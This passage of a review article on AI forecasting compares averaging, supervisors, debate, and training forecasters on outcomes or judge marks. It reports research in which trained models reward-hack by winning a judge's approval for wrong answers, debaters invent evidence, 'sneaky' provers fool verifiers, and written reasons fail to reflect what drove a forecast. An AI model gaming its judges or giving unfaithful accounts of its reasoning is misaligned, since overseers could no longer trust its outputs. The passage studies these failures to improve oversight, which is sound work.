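| One forecast with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts with search | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and makes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor also searches | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten, recalibrated | 0.1076 |

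Search improved the score by 0.0090, averaging the forecasts by 0.0042 and recalibration by 0.0064. A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than their plain average, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. When it could also search, it did better than the average by 0.0015.

That last gain is smaller than the difference between two scores for the same baseline. Alur and colleagues score a single forecast without a supervisor at 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another. They also don't report a significance test for the supervisor.

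The comparison between 0.1125 and 0.1168 does not isolate the value of search either. The searching supervisor's forecast is used only when its confidence is high, and otherwise the average is used. A supervisor that searched, found nothing useful and never reported high confidence would therefore score 0.1140, which still beats the supervisor that only reads. To measure what search contributes, the researchers would have to apply the same rule to both supervisors.

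Leakage is another possible explanation. All these questions had already resolved, and search engines often return pages that have since been updated. In one case, a search limited to material before July 21, 2024 returned a share price from July 2025. After checking 502 search records by hand, the team estimated that 1.65% of results revealed something about the future. Removing every suspicious forecast barely changed the score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But that check left out the supervisor, and a search for the fact in dispute seems especially likely to reveal the outcome.

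It is also unclear whether the supervisor still improves the score once forecasts are recalibrated. The complete system scores 0.1076 on these questions, the same as the recalibrated average without a supervisor. The recalibration pushed forecasts away from 50%, so the averages had been too cautious. A supervisor could correct part of the same fault by replacing some of the averages with bolder forecasts.

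### Exchanges that add no evidence

We can isolate the effect of criticism by comparing forecasts from agents that criticise one another but get no new evidence with a simple pool of forecasts from agents that don't read one another's work. Four studies allow this comparison, all using Brier scores.

| Who exchanges forecasts | Pooled without an exchange | With an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, Schneider and Schramm | 0.162 | 0.153 |
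| Three copies of one model, Schneider and Schramm | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three copies of one model, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| A supervisor reads ten forecasts by the same model, Alur and colleagues | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| Three copies of one model with all documents, Li, Tao and colleagues | 0.221 | 0.202 |

The first two rows use the shared-background groups. In the last row, the pooled score is the average of five answers, so the two methods used nearly the same number of model calls. In the other four rows, the exchange used more calls than pooling but still did worse in three.

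No single row is conclusive, but copies of one model did worse after an exchange in every comparison except the last, where the documents sometimes contained the answer. No document contains the answer when the forecast is about a real future event, so the improvement among different models, though small and uncertain, is the more relevant result.

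## Debates with assigned sides: what happens to confidence and accuracy

Copies of the same model often agree too readily in a peer exchange. Debate discourages this by rewarding each side only for winning.

### The debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model made the most useful true statements. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. In most later experiments, researchers have assigned the two answers instead of letting the models choose.

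In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to check, rather than compare every destination. This works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", in the words of Irving and colleagues, who regarded that as an open empirical question. In their experiment, two programs competed to convince a classifier which handwritten digit an image showed. The classifier saw only the pixels they revealed, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

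Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if debaters can't lie about what they reveal, a condition that holds when they reveal pixels of an image. They add that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. The outcome of a forecast is always hidden in this way when the forecast is made. Debaters can still reveal relevant facts, such as how long companies usually take to file after they start preparing a listing, but these facts support a probability rather than a definite answer.

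Debate experiments seldom measure probabilities. Most use questions with known answers and record how often the judge picks the right one. They can therefore show whether opposing arguments help a judge tell true claims from false ones, but they provide little evidence about calibration.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured the debaters' confidence instead of the judge's. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 debated six policy motions in three rounds. After each speech, the model that gave it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet. The study ran 60 debates in each of four settings. Different models faced each other in one setting, and each model debated a copy of itself in the other three.

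| Setting | Mean bet after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, with each side's bets visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

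Only one side can win a debate, so calibrated bets would average 50% in every setting, whoever won. Prasad and Nguyen could therefore detect miscalibration without reliable verdicts, which they did not have. Their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

If both sides state the same probability p of winning, their average Brier score is 0.25 + (p − 0.5)², whichever side wins. For the average bets in debates between different models, that gives 0.30 after the opening speeches and 0.36 after the final ones. The models' predictions of who would win therefore got worse as they heard more from the other side, and a constant 50% would have scored better at both points, with 0.25. The rise in confidence is also an error in its own right, because a rational forecaster cannot expect to become more confident of winning.

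The rise from 50% to 57.1% is less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%. If both had risen to 50% and the other models hadn't changed, the average would have risen by about 2 of those 7 points. The timing of the bets may also have raised them in every setting, because each model bet right after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from that round. But the timing was the same in all three rounds, so it doesn't easily explain why the bets kept rising.

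The bets did not always match the models' private reasoning. Only 40% to 50% of the explanations included a numerical estimate. Among those that did, the estimate and the bet disagreed in 9.4% of cases when different models debated, and in 20.4% when opponents could see the bets. Prasad and Nguyen see this as a sign that written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. But some of the mismatches may have arisen because the prompt asked models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, and a stake is not the same as a probability. Someone with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet maximizes their expected winnings by staking everything. Some models wrote that they were choosing their bets strategically. Others seem to have treated the bet as a probability. For example, o3-mini opened with exactly 50 every time it was told that its chance was 50%.

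Confidence in winning is also different from belief in a claim. A debater may think the motion it has to defend is mistaken and still expect to win, because it argues well or the judge is easily swayed. The assigned role may itself inflate confidence, as people also judge an event more likely after explaining why it might happen. Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep found in a 2007 study that American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. These results are a good reason not to use an advocate's probability as a forecast, but they don't show that criticism makes a forecaster overconfident when it is free to choose its answer.

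*CRAwDAD* (2025) comes closer to that situation. Two models answered questions about cause and effect, criticised each other's answers and stated their confidence in them. Models that kept their answers after criticism did not become less confident, and those that switched became considerably more confident. The added confidence may be justified, because the exchange also corrected many errors, including 577 cases in which the first speaker had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. Confident opponents persuaded models more easily, perhaps because they had better arguments, or perhaps because the models responded to the stated confidence. Human groups also tend to follow their most confident member.

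In a further test, Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could. Average confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, compared with about 11 points without that instruction. The instruction, a form of the advice to "consider the opposite", prevented most of the increase but did little to reduce the initial overconfidence. No one seems to have repeated the main experiment on newer models.

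### People as judges

The early successes of debate came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that human judges did better with a debate between two people than with a consultancy, in which one person argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker models judge, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate.

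Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. The early gains therefore seem to have come partly from debaters passing on evidence the judge could not see.

Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known technologies used no hidden text. In one question, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest in researching them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading the debate. Other judges had a consultancy with the same model instead. The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

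| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Mean confidence | 58.2 → 67.9 | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The group had started below 50%, so a debate that only made people abandon their first answers and guess would also have raised their accuracy. Still, the arguments seem to have helped people recognise the truth, because only 11% of those who began with the right answer switched, compared with 35% of those who began with the wrong one. If the debate had only made people guess, both groups would have switched equally often.

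Consultancy moved people in both directions about equally, as expected, because the researchers had the consultant argue for the true statement and the false one in separate sessions. If it argues for each equally often, a listener who always believes it will be right half the time. Consultancy is therefore an easy baseline to beat. The experiment also had no group that saw the same facts without advocates.

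The confidence ratings can be compared only roughly with accuracy because they are not probabilities. A rating of 0 meant "not at all confident", even on questions where a blind guess is right half the time. Average confidence was 17 points higher than the percentage of right answers before the debate and 10 points higher afterwards. With consultancy, the gap grew from 6 points to 25. People became more confident in both conditions, but only those who heard both sides became more accurate.

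Their confidence after the debate also tracked their accuracy. Among people who judged the debated claim, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. This rose to 74.0% among those with confidence ratings of at least 75, but was still only 75.0% among those at 85 or above.

Carro and colleagues then combined the individual judgments into groups of three. After debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time. When human judges instead discussed the debate with each other, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Pooling judgments was again at least as useful as discussing them, and it took less effort.

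Rhetoric can sway people even when they hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. A persuasive style moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one model judge.

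### Models as judges

Model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment read the same kind of debate, but their results were much less consistent. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4%* |
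| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

Most of these models already answered most of the questions correctly, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot. Gemma, the smallest, ended up no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy after a consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) as after a debate, so having an opponent didn't prevent the loss. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, but they did not deliberately vary the gap in capability.

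Some model judges also discussed the debates in panels. The researchers used prompts to give each judge a true or false belief about the topic, which let them control which side had the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were alone in their answer gave it up 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of seven, the rates for minority judges were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

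In the three-copy panels, minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with the right answer were slightly more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. It also reversed in mixed panels of three, but that could be chance. These rates may partly measure how models follow instructions, because the prompts told judges to answer from their assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

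Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) report the worst results for assigned sides in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Their judges had to decide whether another model's answer contained a mistake, after one debater argued that it did and another that it didn't. The researchers scored the verdicts with F2, a measure that gives missed mistakes more weight than false alarms. Over ten runs with each of four pairs of models, debate scored 10 to 38 points below the better model of the pair working alone. Debaters invented evidence and overstated their case, which led judges to miss mistakes, and extra rounds of debate made the results worse.

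Chen and colleagues explain this with a model from game theory called cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. A debater's reward depends only on the verdict, so a debater with a false claim has an incentive to sound just like one with a true claim. In one possible equilibrium, the arguments contain no information about the truth. A rational judge would then ignore them and do as well as without a debate, but a gullible judge could do worse. The proof concerns this worst case. It shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee useful arguments, which is consistent with the successes that Khan and Kenton and their colleagues reported. Evidence that the judge can verify, such as an exact quotation from a hidden text, can make it harder for a false claim to sound like a true one.

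The team also tried a collaborative version, in which debaters supplied missing evidence, conceded good points and had their quotations checked automatically. It scored about 2 points higher than the better model alone for three of the four pairs and 1.5 points lower for the fourth. Removing the incentive to win therefore avoided most of the damage, although the quotation checks may also have helped.

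### When a critic helps a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict whether a critic will help. A strong model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with a consultancy, in which the strong model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen, which makes the comparison fairer than one in which the consultant is assigned an answer.

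The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which was the average of F1 for right solutions and F1 for wrong ones. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done some of its own checking.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
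| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings with large gains, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic wrote. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when both conditions hold. That is plausible, but the conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the data can't show whether each is necessary. The prompt can also affect the size of the gain. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

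When the critic helped, it was mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting right ones about as often as before. When a strong model defended its own work unopposed, judges were more likely to accept the work, whether or not it was right. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not help as much as adding the critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the critic's benefit there.

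In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's own, which suggests the judge had largely adopted the critic's verdicts. Someone who knew the critic was reliable could have used its verdicts directly. Argument beyond the opening statements didn't help either, as judges in those pairings who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

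For a forecasting system, this suggests testing a potential critic on settled questions first. If its own forecasts are no better than those of the model it would correct, its disagreement alone is a poor reason to defer to it, although averaging the two forecasts might still help. The critic should also make objections that the forecaster can check. On a programming problem, a critic can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that example. A critic of the OpenAI forecast could list similar companies and how long each took to file. The forecaster could check that list, but not a claim that investors will lose confidence in February. Even in prover-estimator debate, where the critic gives probabilities for small subclaims, a human has to judge the last one.

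## Training forecasters on a critic's approval

A developer with a good critic can have the forecaster consult it before each answer, or can use its judgments to train the forecaster. Only training changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, and answers like the better-rewarded ones become more likely, even when the model later answers without a critic.

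Training also magnifies the critic's mistakes. Suppose a critic slightly overrates rationales that cite many sources. A forecaster that consults this critic once gains little from padding its rationale with sources, but a forecaster trained on the critic's scores will pad some rationales by chance, score slightly higher each time, and eventually pad them all. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores higher by exploiting flaws in the scoring without getting better at the task.

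### Rewards from outcomes and from judges

Training can reward a forecaster for accuracy once the event has resolved, or for reasoning that a judge rates highly without knowing the outcome. Outcome rewards, which don't depend on persuading anyone, are usually the negative of the Brier score or log loss. Statisticians call these scores proper because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

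When a model is trained on outcomes, a question about 2030 yields no reward until 2030, and a single outcome often gives the worse forecast a higher reward. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and the model tries forecasts of 60% and 70%. The 70% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. The 60% forecast is therefore better by 0.01 on average, but the 70% forecast scores better 60% of the time. It would take nearly 400 such questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors.

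An outcome also doesn't show which parts of a rationale were sound, so training on outcomes could produce rationalizations too. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding single outcomes may teach a model to write reasons that explain what happened instead of reasons the evidence supported at the time.

A critic can score each step of a forecaster's reasoning immediately, even on questions that won't resolve for decades. But the critic can reward only what looks like good reasoning, which gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate. *FutureWorld* (2026), which describes a system for training forecasters on the outcomes of live questions, objects that such scores add a step between the reward and the goal.

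*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best substitute for an event's unknown true probability. Prices are available immediately and depend less on luck than a single outcome does, but a model trained on them learns to predict the market.

### Training on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the Brier score as its reward. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated ones, then tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

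Experiments by Turtel and colleagues show how a proper score can still produce overconfidence. Standard GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. In the example above, this gives the 0.07 gain and the 0.13 loss the same weight. The event happens 60% of the time, so training pushes the model towards 70% in 60% of cases and pushes it back equally hard in only 40%, and the forecasts drift towards certainty. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts ended up below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

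In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the larger gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions from news events. They compared five proper scoring rules as rewards and gave no reward for the reasoning. The table shows the main results of both studies.

| Model and reward | Test questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, Brier score (average of seven forecasts after training) | 1,265 | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
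| gpt-oss-120b, Brier score | 965 | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| gpt-oss-120b, log loss | 965 | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a score that mostly weighs errors near 50% | 965 | 0.186 → 0.173 | 0.110 → 0.095 |

Some of the DeepSeek model's gain comes from averaging. The team also based the model's reward on more than outcomes. They deducted reward for gibberish and missing explanations, and the scoring program could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation.

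The 2026 experiment is a cleaner test. Its two best models cut calibration error by roughly half or more, but they ranked events only slightly better than the untrained model. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the untrained model assigned the first a higher probability 72% of the time. This rose to 74% with log loss and 75% with the Brier score. Statistical recalibration can also remove calibration error, and it takes far less computation than training. The best-calibrated model wrote 454 tokens per answer, compared with 663 for the untrained model, so better calibration did not require longer rationales.

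In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 52,000 open questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, the model became so overconfident that its probabilities would have scored better if it had always stated 0%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that under such a reward, a wrong answer earns the same whether the model was confident or cautious.

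Chandak and colleagues then tried a version of the Brier score that gives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If q matches the true chance of being right, the expected reward is q². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of only 0.01, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every right answer raised the expected reward for that guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its true belief. The combined reward gave the best results on a validation set.

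On 302 later test questions, the trained eight-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science tests that were not part of its training, so it had apparently learned something about its own uncertainty that applied beyond forecasting.

### DeepForecaster: training on a judge's marks

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a forecaster without using any outcomes. Their system, DeepForecaster, is built on Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, and searches the web in stages. At the end of each stage except the last, the model writes its probabilities, reasons, evidence and open questions in a notebook. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the notebook.

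Another model, GLM-5.2, judges each stage. It sees only that stage and the notebook from the stage before, and its instructions forbid it to make a forecast of its own. It gives marks for five things:

| Part | What earns marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, covering the main unknowns, and stopping when results become repetitive |
| Evidence | Using reliable, current sources about the right event, and not counting rumours or repeated reports as independent support |
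| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions, considering the main competing scenario, and explaining how the evidence could lead to the outcome |
| Probability | Basing the number on a base rate, a market price or a breakdown into scenarios, and changing it in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeping notes that match what the model found and preserve conflicting evidence and uncertainty |

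Each part has three criteria, worth 0, 1 or 2 points each. The score for a part is its points divided by 6, and U is the mean of the five scores. The reward r for a stage is:

r = U if the judge finds no critical violation, and r = −1 otherwise

Critical violations are invented or untraceable facts, notes that distort the evidence, drifting to a different question or date, using a leaked outcome, and invalid probabilities. A stage that scores 24 of the 30 points receives a reward of 0.8, which falls to −1 if the judge catches one invented fact. If an unnoticed invention would add three points, the model would gain on average from inventing a fact only if the judge caught fewer than about 5% of such inventions. The penalty therefore strongly deters anything the judge can detect, but not flaws the judge always misses.

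Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 4,730 example stages to teach it to use the notebook. They then trained it on the judge's marks for 680 questions, once with GRPO and once with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. They also trained Qwen3.6 without the notebook or the fine-tuning, with the judge giving one mark for the whole search. The table shows Brier scores before and after training on the marks. Polymarket scores without the notebook are calculated from the published gap to the market.

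| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| With notebook, PPO | 0.192 → 0.151 | 0.162 → 0.147 |
| With notebook, GRPO | 0.192 → 0.176 | 0.162 → 0.160 |
| Without notebook, PPO | 0.198 → 0.197 | 0.221 → 0.238 |
| Without notebook, GRPO | 0.198 → 0.179 | 0.221 → 0.162 |

With PPO and the notebook, the system had better Brier scores than every other AI agent in the comparison, including much larger models such as GPT-5.5. Market prices still did better on the Polymarket questions, with a Brier score of 0.134.

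PPO helped only when combined with the notebook, but GRPO helped more without it. This pattern is hard to explain if the rubric itself reliably improves forecasts. Chai and colleagues think the notebook helps because it lets the judge mark each stage separately, but that doesn't explain the GRPO results on Polymarket.

The results have no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the differences. A gain of 0.015 on 126 questions totals 1.9 points of squared error, and avoiding two or three confident mistakes could have produced it. The ForecastBench gain with PPO, 9.4 points over 229 questions, is harder to attribute to chance. However, forecasts about the same week's temperatures or share prices tend to be right or wrong together, so there are fewer independent tests than questions.

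Much of the improvement on Polymarket also came before the model trained on any marks. The notebook alone lowered the score from 0.221 to 0.193, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.162.

#### Did calibration improve?

After training with PPO, the model picked the right side on 97 of the 126 Polymarket questions, one fewer than before. Its better Brier score must therefore come from how confident it was on each question. All 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were right, and so were 27 of the GRPO version's 29. In forecasts with more than 80% confidence, the untrained Qwen3.6 was right 77% of the time, GPT-5.5 79% and the market 95%.

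These figures are encouraging, but they use different cut-offs, and none is for the fine-tuned model before it trained on marks, so they can't show how much the marks contributed. The sample is also small. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time at that level of confidence would have about a one-in-four chance of getting all 26 right, and one who is right 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance.

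More research sometimes raised the model's confidence without improving its accuracy. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 69.8% in its first notebook entry to 74.9% in its last, while its Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.176 to 0.183.

In one published example, the model did find a hidden assumption. Asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, the PPO version gave a probability of 98% after finding a daily high of $189.33. It then took into account that only prices after the market's creation counted, so the earlier high might not qualify. It eventually lowered its forecast to 45%, though it had also looked up a market price that favoured no. The price did not reach $188 in the period that counted.

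Market prices also make the overall results harder to interpret. The judge gives marks for basing a probability on a market price, and the model could find Polymarket's prices on the web. If the model learned to look them up more often, its score would move towards the market's 0.134 even if its reasoning didn't improve. Chai and colleagues don't separate this effect from the others.

#### The missing comparison

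Chai and colleagues' results suggest that a model can become a better forecaster by training on a judge's marks, at least with one algorithm and one way of organising the search. They did not train any version on outcomes, so their results don't show that marks work as well as outcomes. The Good Judgment Project's experiment on accountability included that comparison, and people scored on their process wrote more persuasive rationales but made worse forecasts than people scored on accuracy.

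One argument for marks is that they provide more feedback per question. With four attempts per question and almost five stages per attempt, 680 questions produced roughly 13,000 marks, each for a particular piece of reasoning. Chai and colleagues also prove that marks can give a less noisy training signal than outcomes while pushing the model in the same direction on average. The proof assumes that each mark equals the change in expected final reward that the stage caused, so the judge would have to know how much each stage improved the forecast. Less accurate marks can still be a better signal than outcomes if their errors are small compared with the noise from luck that they remove, but the experiments don't measure those errors. Forecasts in which the researchers found reasoning errors were also right about as often as the others, so it is unclear how much the kind of reasoning the judge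 rewards would improve accuracy.

We can't settle the matter by comparing DeepForecaster's gains with those of the outcome-trained models, because the models, questions and search tools all differed. A fair test would use copies of the same fine-tuned model and the same questions, rewarding one copy according to its Brier score and another according to the judge's marks. It would also include a third copy with no further training, whose forecasts would be averaged and recalibrated. Waiting for outcomes wouldn't delay the test much, since the questions Chai and colleagues generated for training resolved within three to seven days. The experimenters would only need to store the search results so that the model couldn't find the answers online.

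### Learning to please the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models to follow general instructions, using marks from other small models acting as judges. A stronger model then checked the results. When the judges gave marks without reasoning first, their marks kept rising as training continued, while the scores from the stronger model fell. Giving these judges written rubrics didn't solve the problem.

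Models trained with judges that reasoned before marking learned to write answers that misled both the judge and the stronger model. The stronger model gave these answers high scores, which made the reasoning judges seem to work much better. A second AI judge is therefore a poor check on the first, since the same tricks may work on both.

DeepForecaster passed a harder test because its forecasts were scored against real events, which its arguments couldn't change. Its better Brier scores show that it had not simply learned to win approval from its judge, GLM-5.2. But it trained for only 136 rounds, compared with up to 1,200 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, so longer training might still have taught it to exploit the judge.

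#### Approval that depends on being right

Two projects from 2024 tried to prevent this by rewarding approval only for right answers. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to answer trivia questions for a listener, another model that accepted or rejected each answer. The listener couldn't see the answer and had to judge by how confident the rest of the text sounded. The best outcomes for the trained model were a right answer that the listener accepted or a wrong one that it rejected. A rejected right answer was worse, and an accepted wrong answer was worst.

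The models learned to hedge when they were likely to be wrong and to sound authoritative when they were likely to be right. The listener's calibration error fell by 7.8 points on average. In a test with human listeners, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model, with no significant drop in the number of right answers they accepted. Training on an audience's reactions can therefore improve calibration if the reward also depends on whether the answers are correct.

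The same year, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with a prover-verifier game, an idea Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. They trained a small verifier to tell right solutions to school math problems from wrong ones. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. Training only for right answers could make solutions harder to follow, so a forecaster trained only on outcomes might also write rationales that are less useful to a critic.

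Both methods require knowing which answers are right during training. With forecasts, developers would have to wait for events to resolve, and a single outcome would often count against a good forecast. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a rationale that correctly led readers to 30% would count as misleading. A better version would reward the model based on the Brier score of its readers' probabilities after they read the rationale. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded people in a similar way in its 2022 tournament, on the questions that resolved soon enough.

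#### Adding an opponent

Debate is meant to keep the judge reliable when the right answers aren't known. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success on questions about stories. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate with a stronger model and competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions, and a weaker judge decided whether each was right. In one version, the same model also played a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

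Without the critic, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher. The critic often pointed out real gaps, but it also learned to quibble. Prompts telling it to confirm right solutions made no difference in the end, because it got more reward for attacking them.

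Critics can exploit the judge too. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar experiment from the same year by Wells and others, in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

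No one seems to have trained forecasters this way yet. A judge of forecasts can't work out the answer, as a mathematics judge can at least try to do, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones without that check. But the outcomes eventually become known, so developers could train on a judge's marks, keep scoring the model on events that have since resolved, and stop when the marks keep rising but the Brier scores no longer improve.

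## Audits of written reasons: hidden assumptions or rationalizations

A critic who reads a rationale may find a factual error, a skipped step or an unstated assumption. Correcting the flaw improves the forecast only if the forecast depended on it. If the reasons are rationalizations, the forecaster can concede every objection without changing the forecast.

### Whether the reasons produce the forecast

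Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. People's explanations are often unfaithful. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites work from 1977 by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the rightmost pair, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

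Researchers can change a language model's prompt and see whether its forecast and written reasons change together. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes such a test on an eight-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting, in which researchers removed news articles one at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. In 460 cases, removing one article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs of the same prompt, so a critic comparing the rationales would not have seen that the article mattered.

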